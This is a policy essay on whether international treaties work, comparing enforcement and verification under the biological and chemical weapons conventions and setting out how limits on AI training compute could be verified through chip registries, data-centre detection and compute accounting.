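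Downs later compared a set of environmental agreements and found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement, where 1 would be a perfect match. This supports the claim that states attach stronger enforcement to deeper commitments, but it does not show that the enforcement worked. Enforcement provisions are also uncommon. In a sample of 152 environmental treaties, only 5% of the tasks that governments delegated to others concerned enforcement and 12% monitoring, according to Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features*.

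Some legal theorists think enforcement is harmful because it discourages states from joining and makes members suspicious of one another. Downs examined 21 environmental agreements and concluded that enforcement was less of a barrier to expansion than these critics claim.

### States that would have obeyed anyway

Governments choose which treaties to join and what to write in them. Suppose 100 states consider a ban on some weapon. Sixty have no interest in it, and all of them join. The other 40 stay out, and half of them build it. A researcher would find that no party has the weapon and half of non-parties do. The treaty would look very effective even though it had not changed any state's decision.

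The selection problem led to a well-known exchange over the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Article VIII commits a government not to restrict payments for everyday foreign transactions, such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted this duty were less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein asked whether the promise had restrained them or whether they had promised because they already intended to keep payments free. Researchers can adjust for factors such as income and trade, but they have no data on a government's private intentions, so von Stein used a statistical model that tried to account for such hidden reasons for signing. She concluded that the legal commitment had little constraining power of its own.

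Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. For example, a government might accept Article VIII because it already favours free payments, and then find the promise hard to break in a currency crisis. Evidence that treaties screen their members therefore does not show that they fail to constrain them. Simmons and Hopkins also objected that von Stein's statistical method relied on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors were distributed, and that it might not settle on the right answer even with unlimited data. In their view, selection bias explained little of the difference between the two sets of results.

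Simmons and Hopkins seem right about the theory, but the size of the effect is much less certain, because capable researchers studying the same treaty article with different methods reached opposite conclusions. Comparing a state before and after it joins would not fully solve the problem, since governments often join just after changing policy for other reasons.

### The 2022 meta-analysis

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the broadest attempt to measure what treaties achieve, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties and pooled the 82 that they judged to be of higher quality and that reported enough detail. This gave them 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

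Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. They found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for ignoring them.

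The study also compared four design features. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. The researchers define an enforcement mechanism as a specific consequence set out in the treaty, such as a financial penalty or expulsion, that a court, committee or other authority can impose. They found no such association for complaint, oversight or transparency procedures. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan they published in advance, already included the enforcement comparison, which makes it less likely that they tried many comparisons and reported the one that came out well.

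This is the best statistical support for the enforcement school, but several things limit what it can show.

- The evidence outside trade is thin. The pooled studies covered only five environmental treaties, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or lack rigorous studies that could show a benefit. For security treaties in particular, the absence of a significant result should not count as proof of failure.
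- States choose whether to accept an enforcement mechanism. Those that intend to comply have less to fear from one, so the selection problem affects this finding too.
- To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the researchers converted each estimate into a statistic that measures how clearly it differs from zero. That number also depends on the size of the study. The pooled result therefore cannot tell a government how much harm a treaty prevented.
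- Even the result for trade is less settled than it looks. Economists still dispute how much WTO membership increases trade, and their answers change with the countries they compare, the other trade agreements they allow for and the statistical method.

Trade and finance treaties also worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?*. This complicates the idea that treaties work because violators are punished. It may be because a country can raise tariffs against a violator without a treaty clause that permits it. Downs counts such informal retaliation as enforcement, but a researcher who looks for penalties in the treaty's text will miss it.

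Treaties' effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller at ratification, and absent when the treaties entered into force, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He and his colleagues think that the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, through public attention and contact between officials. Governments might also adjust early because they expect penalties later. Or they might sign when they are already changing course, in which case the treaty causes little of the change.

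The evidence is too uneven to support Poirier and Hoffman's conclusion that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. But nobody has shown that oversight and transparency are enough by themselves, and governments proposing a treaty with neither penalties nor any other reason to comply should explain why they expect it to work.

### An arms treaty that seems to have worked

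Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). All parties to the treaty except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They found that states that had ratified it were less likely to pursue such weapons, even after they tried to adjust for states with little interest in the bomb being more likely to join.

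Raustiala had used the same treaty as an example of compliance that required many states to do nothing new. Both views can be right, because a treaty that leaves most of its parties unaffected can still be important if it restrains a few states that might have built a bomb. The adjustment for selection could be disputed, as it was between von Stein and Simmons, so the result is evidence of an effect but not a precise measure of it. It is still a good reason to distrust any general claim that security treaties do not work. The pooled average covers treaties with very different rules, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has international inspections, which the BWC lacks.

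### What can carry over to biotechnology and AI

No comparable study of the Framework Convention on AI, the BWC or the Oviedo Convention is possible yet. The Framework Convention is not yet in force. Too few states remain outside the BWC for a useful comparison, and governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers cannot reliably tell who has broken it. Births from edited embryos are so rare everywhere that parties to the Oviedo Convention would look much like non-parties even if the treaty had no effect.

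We therefore have only arguments from older treaties, and the most useful one concerns depth, meaning how much a treaty requires a state to change its behavior. The same text can require little of one party and a great deal of another. Suppose that all 193 UN members joined a treaty limiting the training of frontier AI systems. Most of them have no company capable of breaking it. If the United States and China ignored the treaty, it would fail even if the other 99% of parties complied.

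Depth can also change after a treaty begins. A worldwide ban on heritable gene editing would require most countries to give up little today because few clinics could offer it. If editing became safe and profitable, the ban would become much deeper, and good compliance in the early years would be a poor guide to what governments would do next. Punishments that were adequate at the start might then need to be harsher.

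States can sustain a deep treaty by reducing the gain from cheating as well as by punishing it more harshly. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Researchers who gave up mirror bacteria could still work with mirror molecules, but an AI developer in a race has no obvious similar substitute.

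Managerial remedies remain the sensible choice for states that are willing to comply but lack laws, money or trained staff. For governments with much to gain from cheating, the evidence favours substantial penalties for violations, although it does not show that a single international body should impose them. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement is often decentralised, as it was when individual ports detained the tankers.

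Governments could make the effects of future treaties easier to judge by recording, before any limits take effect, how many large AI systems their companies train or how many clinics are preparing to edit embryos. Researchers would then have a baseline for estimating what each treaty changed.

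## Verification: the biological and chemical weapons treaties compared

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) are about as similar as any two arms control treaties. Each bans an entire class of weapon while allowing peaceful use of the same materials, and nearly every country has joined both. The CWC has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Its compliance body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), employs about 500 people, while the BWC has a four-person unit and no inspectors.

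Inspections alone cannot account for all the differences between the two treaties' records, because chemical weapons are also easier to detect than biological ones and more useful on a battlefield.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | Yearly returns that parties have promised to make, though the treaty does not require them | Compulsory, for weapons and parts of civilian industry |
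| Routine inspection | None | Weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Only through the UN Security Council | Any party can demand one |
| Best-known breaches | The secret Soviet programme | Syria's hidden weapons and gas attacks; poisonings that Western governments attribute to Russia |

### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I of the BWC allows parties to have biological agents and toxins only in types and quantities justified by peaceful or protective work. Other articles require them to destroy existing stocks or convert them to peaceful use, refuse to help anyone make biological weapons, assist any party endangered by an attack, and share biological knowledge and equipment for peaceful purposes.

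Analysts call the rule in Article I the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that it keeps the ban up to date by covering pathogens and techniques that nobody has discovered yet. But it makes a breach hard to recognise. An inspector who finds a flask of anthrax bacteria has to judge what its owner intends, because the same flask is legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant.

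### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the BWC's records, and it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Soon after signing the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a network of outwardly civilian institutes and factories whose medical work hid research on using anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Biopreparat and the army's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

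After anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but had no right to send inspectors, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit. They mapped the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

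Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and revealed the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American experts toured four sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned the laboratories and avoided many questions, but the experts concluded from the size of the plants and the aerosol test chambers that the sites were part of a weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia agreed to more visits, but these stopped in the mid-1990s before foreign experts had seen the main military laboratories.

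Experts could therefore recognise a large biological programme once inside it, even after its managers had prepared for their visit. But they got inside only because a defector had told them where to look and the Soviet government decided to let them in.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have added inspections to the BWC. By the spring of 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required parties to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new international organisation would have visited some declared sites at random, and a party could have asked it to investigate a suspicious facility or outbreak elsewhere.

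On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and told the other delegations that redrafting would not make it acceptable to the United States. The US government believed that the protocol would do little to expose or deter cheats, who could pass off weapons work as legitimate research. It also feared that visitors would learn commercial secrets from American companies and military secrets from biodefence laboratories. Its other main objection was that the protocol could weaken export controls, which several developing countries wanted to restrict.

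There is some tension between objecting that visits would reveal too little to expose a weapons programme and objecting that they would reveal enough to damage a drug company. The objections could both be true, because an honest company would show visitors its real process while a cheat would show them a cover story. But the draft allowed hosts to limit what visitors saw, and chemical companies already accepted inspections under the CWC. The American objection was stronger as a warning against expecting certainty than as a reason to prefer no inspections at all.

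The other parties did not want to continue without the country with the largest biotechnology industry, and the talks collapsed. That autumn, somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI later blamed a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. Occasional visits by international inspectors would probably not have stopped him.

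### The talks since 2022

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention hold a review conference about every five years. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, says it ended a 21-year deadlock by putting verification back on the agenda. The conference set up a working group on seven topics: compliance and verification, transparency, national laws, scientific developments, peaceful cooperation, help after an attack, and the treaty's institutions and finances.

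Although the group needs consensus, the conference encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. When its December 2025 session closed, delegates had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft, according to CBW Events (2025).

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on about 93.5% of the text, either formally or in informal consultations. The chair put the figure at 98.2% if passages with disputed words in brackets were also counted, according to a UN machine transcript of the closing meeting. Agreement is less close than these percentages make it look, because every paragraph is provisional until the parties accept the whole report. On the first day of the session, some delegations objected to wording that had already passed in informal talks.

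Several disputes remained after August:

- **Trade.** Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge those refusals, and they also object to economic sanctions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an assessment by an American non-profit group, describes transfer controls as still deeply contested.
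- **Verification.** The parties agree that the next review conference should create a new group, open to all of them, to discuss compliance and verification. They have disagreed over whether to mention legally binding measures. The United States also wanted discussion to focus on the articles that ban and eliminate weapons, while others wanted to include duties such as peaceful cooperation. Delegates settled most of the list of topics on the last day in August by following the wording of Article I, as a UN transcript of that morning's meeting records.
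- **Decisions.** Delegations disagree about how far consensus should govern the new bodies, and whether the parties' annual meetings should be able to take decisions between review conferences.
- **Money and membership.** They have yet to settle who may contribute to a fund for cooperation, since some want to accept donors such as the EU, which is not a party. They also disagree about gender and regional balance among the scientific advisers.

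CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions, although the United States also held up several paragraphs in August. The last session opens on 7 December 2026 and has five working days. The parties will set the dates of the 2027 review conference at their annual meeting the following week. Bencini warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered whether to work instead through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

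Even complete success in December would not create any inspectors. The draft proposes one body for scientific advice and another for cooperation, and the new verification group would start its discussions only after the 2027 conference. If its conclusions had to wait for the following conference, they would not take effect before 2032.

### How the chemical treaty checks its parties

A government that joins the CWC has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it owns and the factories that made them. It must also report every year on civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals. The treaty lists these chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with very few peaceful uses, such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains weapons ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that factories now use to make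 plastics.

OPCW inspectors check these declarations through routine inspections. They watch governments destroy their weapons and confirm the quantities. They give most civilian plants two to five days' notice, then compare the equipment with the declaration and look for signs of undeclared production. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, they made about 240 industrial inspections a year. These visits are a good way to catch false statements about a declared factory but are unlikely to uncover an undeclared one.

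The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections. Any party can demand that inspectors visit any place on another party's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council of 41 member states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can cover sensitive equipment or limit access to some rooms, but must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

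No party is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal intelligence sources, and might face an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has moved the evidence, a guilty government can claim that they have cleared it. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some governments, but after almost 30 years without a known request, they have good reason to think the risk of facing one is small.

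### What inspectors confirmed, and what they missed

The CWC's greatest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Both missed the treaty's deadline by years. The British official Damian Johnson called this work "one of the great success stories of international arms control", according to the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*.

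The treaty did not cause all of this destruction. In 1985, before the CWC existed, the US Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. But inspectors gave each government evidence that its rivals were destroying their weapons too, which none could have taken on trust after the Soviet biological weapons programme.

#### Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed and destroyed. The OPCW considered the declaration incomplete and set up a special team to resolve the gaps, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*. UN and OPCW investigators later concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine in attacks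 that killed or injured thousands, as i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports. Syria and Russia denied that government forces had used these weapons.

Inspectors could learn much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. They had information about more than 100 possible sites besides the 26 Assad had declared. By January 2026 they had visited 23 locations with the new government's help, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at undeclared sites, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

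The inspectors had therefore been right to distrust Assad's declaration for more than a decade. They could show that his government's account was inconsistent, but they could not find the missing weapons until Syria had a government that wanted them found.

#### Russia

Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents under inspection but never declared any of the nerve agents known as Novichoks. In 2018 one of these agents poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, and later killed a British woman, Dawn Sturgess. Another poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Britain blames Russia for these attacks. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain's foreign ministry also accuses Russia of systematically using riot control agents in Ukraine. The CWC lets police use such agents but bans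 them as a method of warfare. Russia denies breaking the treaty.

OPCW laboratories confirmed that the poison in the Skripal and Navalny cases was a Novichok-type nerve agent, but the organisation did not say who had used it. Britain did not request a challenge inspection. A government can hide the small amount needed for an assassination much more easily than an arsenal, so inspectors might well have found nothing.

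Britain believes that Russia very probably used epibatidine, a toxin found in poison frogs, against Navalny in 2024. Both the BWC and the CWC cover toxins, so using such a poison can breach both treaties, but only the CWC has laboratories. Britain has backed a plan for the OPCW to build a network of laboratories that can identify biological toxins.

Governments may still disagree about what happened even when laboratory evidence improves. In 2024 a UN General Assembly committee voted 155 to 9 for a resolution condemning chemical attacks in countries including Syria and Britain. Russia, China, Iran and Syria were among those voting against, according to the UN's *First Committee Sends Six Texts on Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

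### Investigating a suspected attack

The closest equivalent to an inspectorate for biological weapons is the UN secretary-general's mechanism, which dates from 1987. A UN member state can report a suspected chemical or biological attack, and the secretary-general can assemble a team from experts and laboratories governments have nominated in advance. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors and needs the cooperation of the country where the attack took place. It covers only the use of weapons, so it would not have applied to Biopreparat's secret research.

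The best-known investigation was in Syria in 2013, before Syria joined the CWC. The team confirmed that somebody had used sarin, but its instructions did not allow it to say who. No secretary-general has yet used the mechanism to investigate a suspected biological attack.

In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked for a review of the mechanism's procedures, which have not changed since 1990, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The science has changed since then, but a review would also give governments that dislike independent investigations a chance to weaken the mechanism.

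Recent allegations of chemical weapons use by Sudan's army show how slowly an investigation can begin. A UN spokesman promised in September 2026 that the UN would investigate if given a mandate, according to The National's *UN ready to investigate use of chemical weapons in Sudan civil war* (2026). Britain urged Sudan's government, which is currently investigating the allegations against its own army, to complete that investigation and share the findings with the OPCW.

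The lack of inspectors can also hurt a government that has done nothing wrong. In 2022 Russia became the first party to use the BWC's complaint procedure, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine said the work was for public health. The Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. No standing body could inspect the laboratories and publish a technical judgement that other governments might trust.

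### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose inspectors visit 4,000 biological laboratories, and 1 in 200 is breaking the treaty. The inspectors catch 80% of the violators and wrongly flag 5% of the compliant laboratories.

| | All laboratories | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Honest | 3,980 | 199 | 3,781 |
| Total | 4,000 | 215 | 3,785 |

Only 16 of the 215 flagged laboratories, about 7%, are guilty. The inspectors have a good detection rate, but there are so many honest laboratories that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real discoveries.

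These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for biology. But dual-use laboratories will produce many false alarms because their legitimate work can look like a weapons programme. A vaccine factory needs large fermenters, and a biodefence laboratory may keep dangerous bacteria and test how they spread through the air. Honest companies and governments have reason to fear a system that would put them under suspicion so often. A guilty government could also defend itself by pointing out that inspectors had flagged respectable laboratories for the same equipment.

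A false alarm can have serious consequences. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because of a soil sample taken nearby. Independent evidence never established that the factory made weapons. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) cites the attack as a warning about remote verification. It says the suspicion concerned biological weapons, but the US government claimed at the time that the soil contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, a chemical weapon.

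Inspecting flagged sites again would help. If the second inspection were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, about 56% of the laboratories flagged twice would be guilty. In practice the errors would be related, because a harmless fermenter that looked suspicious on the first visit would look suspicious on the second. Inspectors would learn more from different evidence, such as purchase records or interviews with staff.

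Starting with a better list of sites helps even more. Suppose intelligence narrows the search to a group of sites where one in five is used for prohibited work. With the same error rates, 80% of the sites that inspectors flag on their first visit would be used for such work. This is a strong argument for challenge inspections, since a government that requests one should already have a specific reason for suspicion. Routine visits can still check declarations, but suspicions they raise should lead to further inquiry before any accusation.

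The same problem applies to the American plan to monitor compliance with the BWC using AI. President Donald Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would pioneer an AI verification system, according to Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, a personal newsletter that favours the idea. AI could examine far more purchases, publications and facilities than human inspectors. But if it examined 40,000 laboratories with the error rates above, it would wrongly flag about 1,990 of them. The United States and Germany held an event on AI tools during the August talks. They expected some of the opportunities to come only when AI models are more mature and better data is available, according to their description of the event on UNODA's meeting page (2026).

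### Can biology be verified at all?

Sceptics are right that a ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons. A chemical arsenal usually involves tonnes of material, so inspectors can compare what went into a factory with what came out. Bacteria multiply, so a government can keep a small sample in a freezer, grow a large quantity when it needs one and sterilise the equipment afterwards. Lewis recalls that restrictions on breweries were considered in earlier efforts to control biological weapons, because brewing equipment can also produce germs.

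UN inspectors nevertheless built a strong case that Iraq had a hidden biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq denied that it had produced biological weapons. The inspectors discovered that in 1988 it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed only a few hundred kilograms a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents, and later that year it admitted that it had put them in bombs and missile warheads.

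This took four years, even though Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had given the inspectors unusually strong powers. The inspectors had also visited Al Hakam, the main production plant, where officials claimed to be making animal feed. An ordinary treaty would give inspectors much less access. The case still shows that biological production can leave evidence for inspectors to find, at least when a programme is large enough to need industrial supplies.

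Inspections may also deter governments even if they don't catch every breach. Suppose that inspectors visit one declared site in ten each year and spot 80% of the breaches at the sites they visit. A prohibited project at a declared site would then have an 8% chance of being detected in any year. If that chance stays the same every year, it adds up to 57% over ten years and 81% over twenty, which is roughly how long the Soviet programme lasted after the BWC was signed. A government planning a lasting programme would have to take that risk seriously. It could avoid these visits by using an undeclared site, but it would then have to hide the building, the staff and the supplies, any of which could give inspectors a target for a challenge inspection.

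Compulsory declarations would strengthen this kind of deterrence, because it is much easier to prove that a government failed to declare a fermenter than to prove why a laboratory owns one. The BWC has only a weak system of declarations. Parties submitted 117 annual returns in 2025, the sixth record total in a row, according to CBW Events (2025). More than a third of the parties still submitted nothing, and no inspector checks the returns.

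It is harder to show that partial transparency has deterred anyone. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events gives the BWC much of the credit. Lewis's explanation is that germs are difficult to use and may infect the attacker. The limited spread is consistent with either explanation. Since 1997, confirmed use of chemical weapons has far exceeded that of biological weapons, even though only the chemical treaty has inspectors. This does not mean that inspection fails, because armies find chemical weapons more useful and a biological attack can pass for a natural outbreak.

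On this evidence, no treaty could guarantee that nobody is making a biological weapon, but that is a poor reason to reject inspections. A system with compulsory declarations, routine visits and challenge inspections that governments were willing to use would make it much riskier for a state to run another programme on the Soviet scale. It would do little about a lone scientist or a small team. The Iraqi case suggests that inspectors should pay as much attention to suppliers as to laboratories, and governments could do the same with suppliers of made-to-order DNA and AI chips.

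## What could be inspected: AI chips and made-to-order DNA

Deliveries of computer chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the imports of growth media that helped reveal Iraq's biological weapons program. In biology, inspectors could also count orders for synthetic DNA.

### What there is to count

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers, mentions several things a government might want to know about a rival's AI systems: the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer carried out, the uses of the finished system and the amount of processing capacity involved, which people in the field call compute. Most of these are facts about software, which give an outsider little to count. Compute is different because it requires specialised chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity.

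*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed ways of controlling compute and gives three reasons for starting with compute: outsiders can detect it, governments can withhold it through export controls, and engineers can measure it in operations performed.

There is less to inspect in biology than in AI, since stocks of bacteria are hardly worth counting. But many experiments now begin with an order to a DNA company, which can count and read those orders.

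A choke point is a scarce input or supplier that an activity depends on and where someone can monitor or stop that activity. AI chips have several. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors and that only three companies make the fast memory that goes with them.

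DNA synthesis is a much weaker choke point than AI chips, because dozens of companies sell DNA and the equipment fits in an ordinary laboratory. But a seller who receives a request for a smallpox gene can infer something about what the buyer could do with it, whereas an order for AI chips looks the same whatever the buyer plans to train.

### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into checking that declared computing was what its owner claimed and checking that nobody is computing in secret. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

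A chip registry would help find secret computing. The factory would give each chip a unique identifier and report it. Later owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Inspectors would visit data centres, read the identifiers on a sample of chips and compare them with the registry. If chips were missing, the owner would have to explain where they went. Ansari thinks such a registry needs engineering work but no new research. Chips already in use would enter the registry through declarations when the treaty began.

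Existing export controls show that sales records are not enough to track AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but the rules govern sales and do not verify where the chips end up. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators pieced together this and similar cases from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

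Chips could also supply evidence of their own location. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can go faster, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes export-control checks that could be in place in about a year, covering the location, buyer and use of chips.

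A registry will not reveal chips that were never registered, so inspectors would also need to look for the data centres that house them. Their size is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. The kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets can cool a thousand, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that their threshold for detection rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. A government trying to hide a data centre might also conceal one much larger than 10 megawatts.

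Electricity records have similar limits. A large data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors monitoring power use would mistake other work for AI training. Including smaller sites also greatly increases the number to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, and those above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors searching the larger group would face many false alarms, as would inspectors of biological laboratories.

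Using public information, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

### How many chips a training run needs

Whether a million missing chips would matter depends on how many a violator needs. That number is the total computation the training run requires divided by the computation one chip can do in the time available.

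Suppose a developer wants to train a frontier system with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's advertised maximum, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

These chips use about a kilowatt each, or 145 megawatts in total, roughly 14 times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The million missing chips would be enough for six or seven such runs at once if they were just as fast and one violator controlled them all.

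The example is realistic in size. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model. Those chips were probably newer and faster than the ones assumed in the example.

If better training methods produced the same system with a tenth of the operations, the developer would need only 14,500 chips for 100 days. A violator willing to wait 200 days would need about 7,200, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect.

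| Training run, in operations | Chips for 100 days | Approximate power | Would satellites find it, if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | Yes |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (the example) | 145,000 | 145 MW | Yes |
| 5 × 10²⁵ (after a tenfold gain) | 14,500 | 14.5 MW | Probably |
| 5 × 10²⁴ (after a hundredfold gain) | 1,450 | 1.5 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | No |

The top and bottom rows show the highest and lowest limits on AI training in the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Inspectors could use satellites to detect a breach of the highest limit, but the hardware needed to breach the lowest would fit in a few shipping containers.

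Nobody knows how fast training efficiency will improve. If it tripled every year, the run in the example would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about two and a half years. If it only doubled every year, that would take almost four years. As efficiency improved, a treaty with a fixed ceiling on operations would allow increasingly capable systems. If governments lowered the ceiling to prevent this, they would have to police smaller and smaller sites. The treaty would need a procedure for revising the ceiling quickly.

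### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could start visiting known data centres immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology inspection in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors in laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees about their work. But a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

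Researchers have therefore proposed a kind of bookkeeping, which they call compute accounting:

1. The developer declares each large job. During training, it regularly saves copies of the unfinished model and records the data it used.
2. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if somebody altered the file later.
3. The inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results.
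4. They add up the work they have verified and subtract it from what the data centre could have done, which they estimate from its chips and power use.

The chip time that inspectors cannot verify has to be too little for a forbidden run. Suppose a data centre has 200,000 chips of the kind in the example, which gives it 20 million chip-days over 100 days. If inspectors verify 90% of them, 2 million remain unverified. The forbidden run needs about 14.5 million, so it cannot have taken place there. After a tenfold efficiency gain, the run would need only 1.45 million and would fit into the unverified part, even if inspectors still verified 90%.

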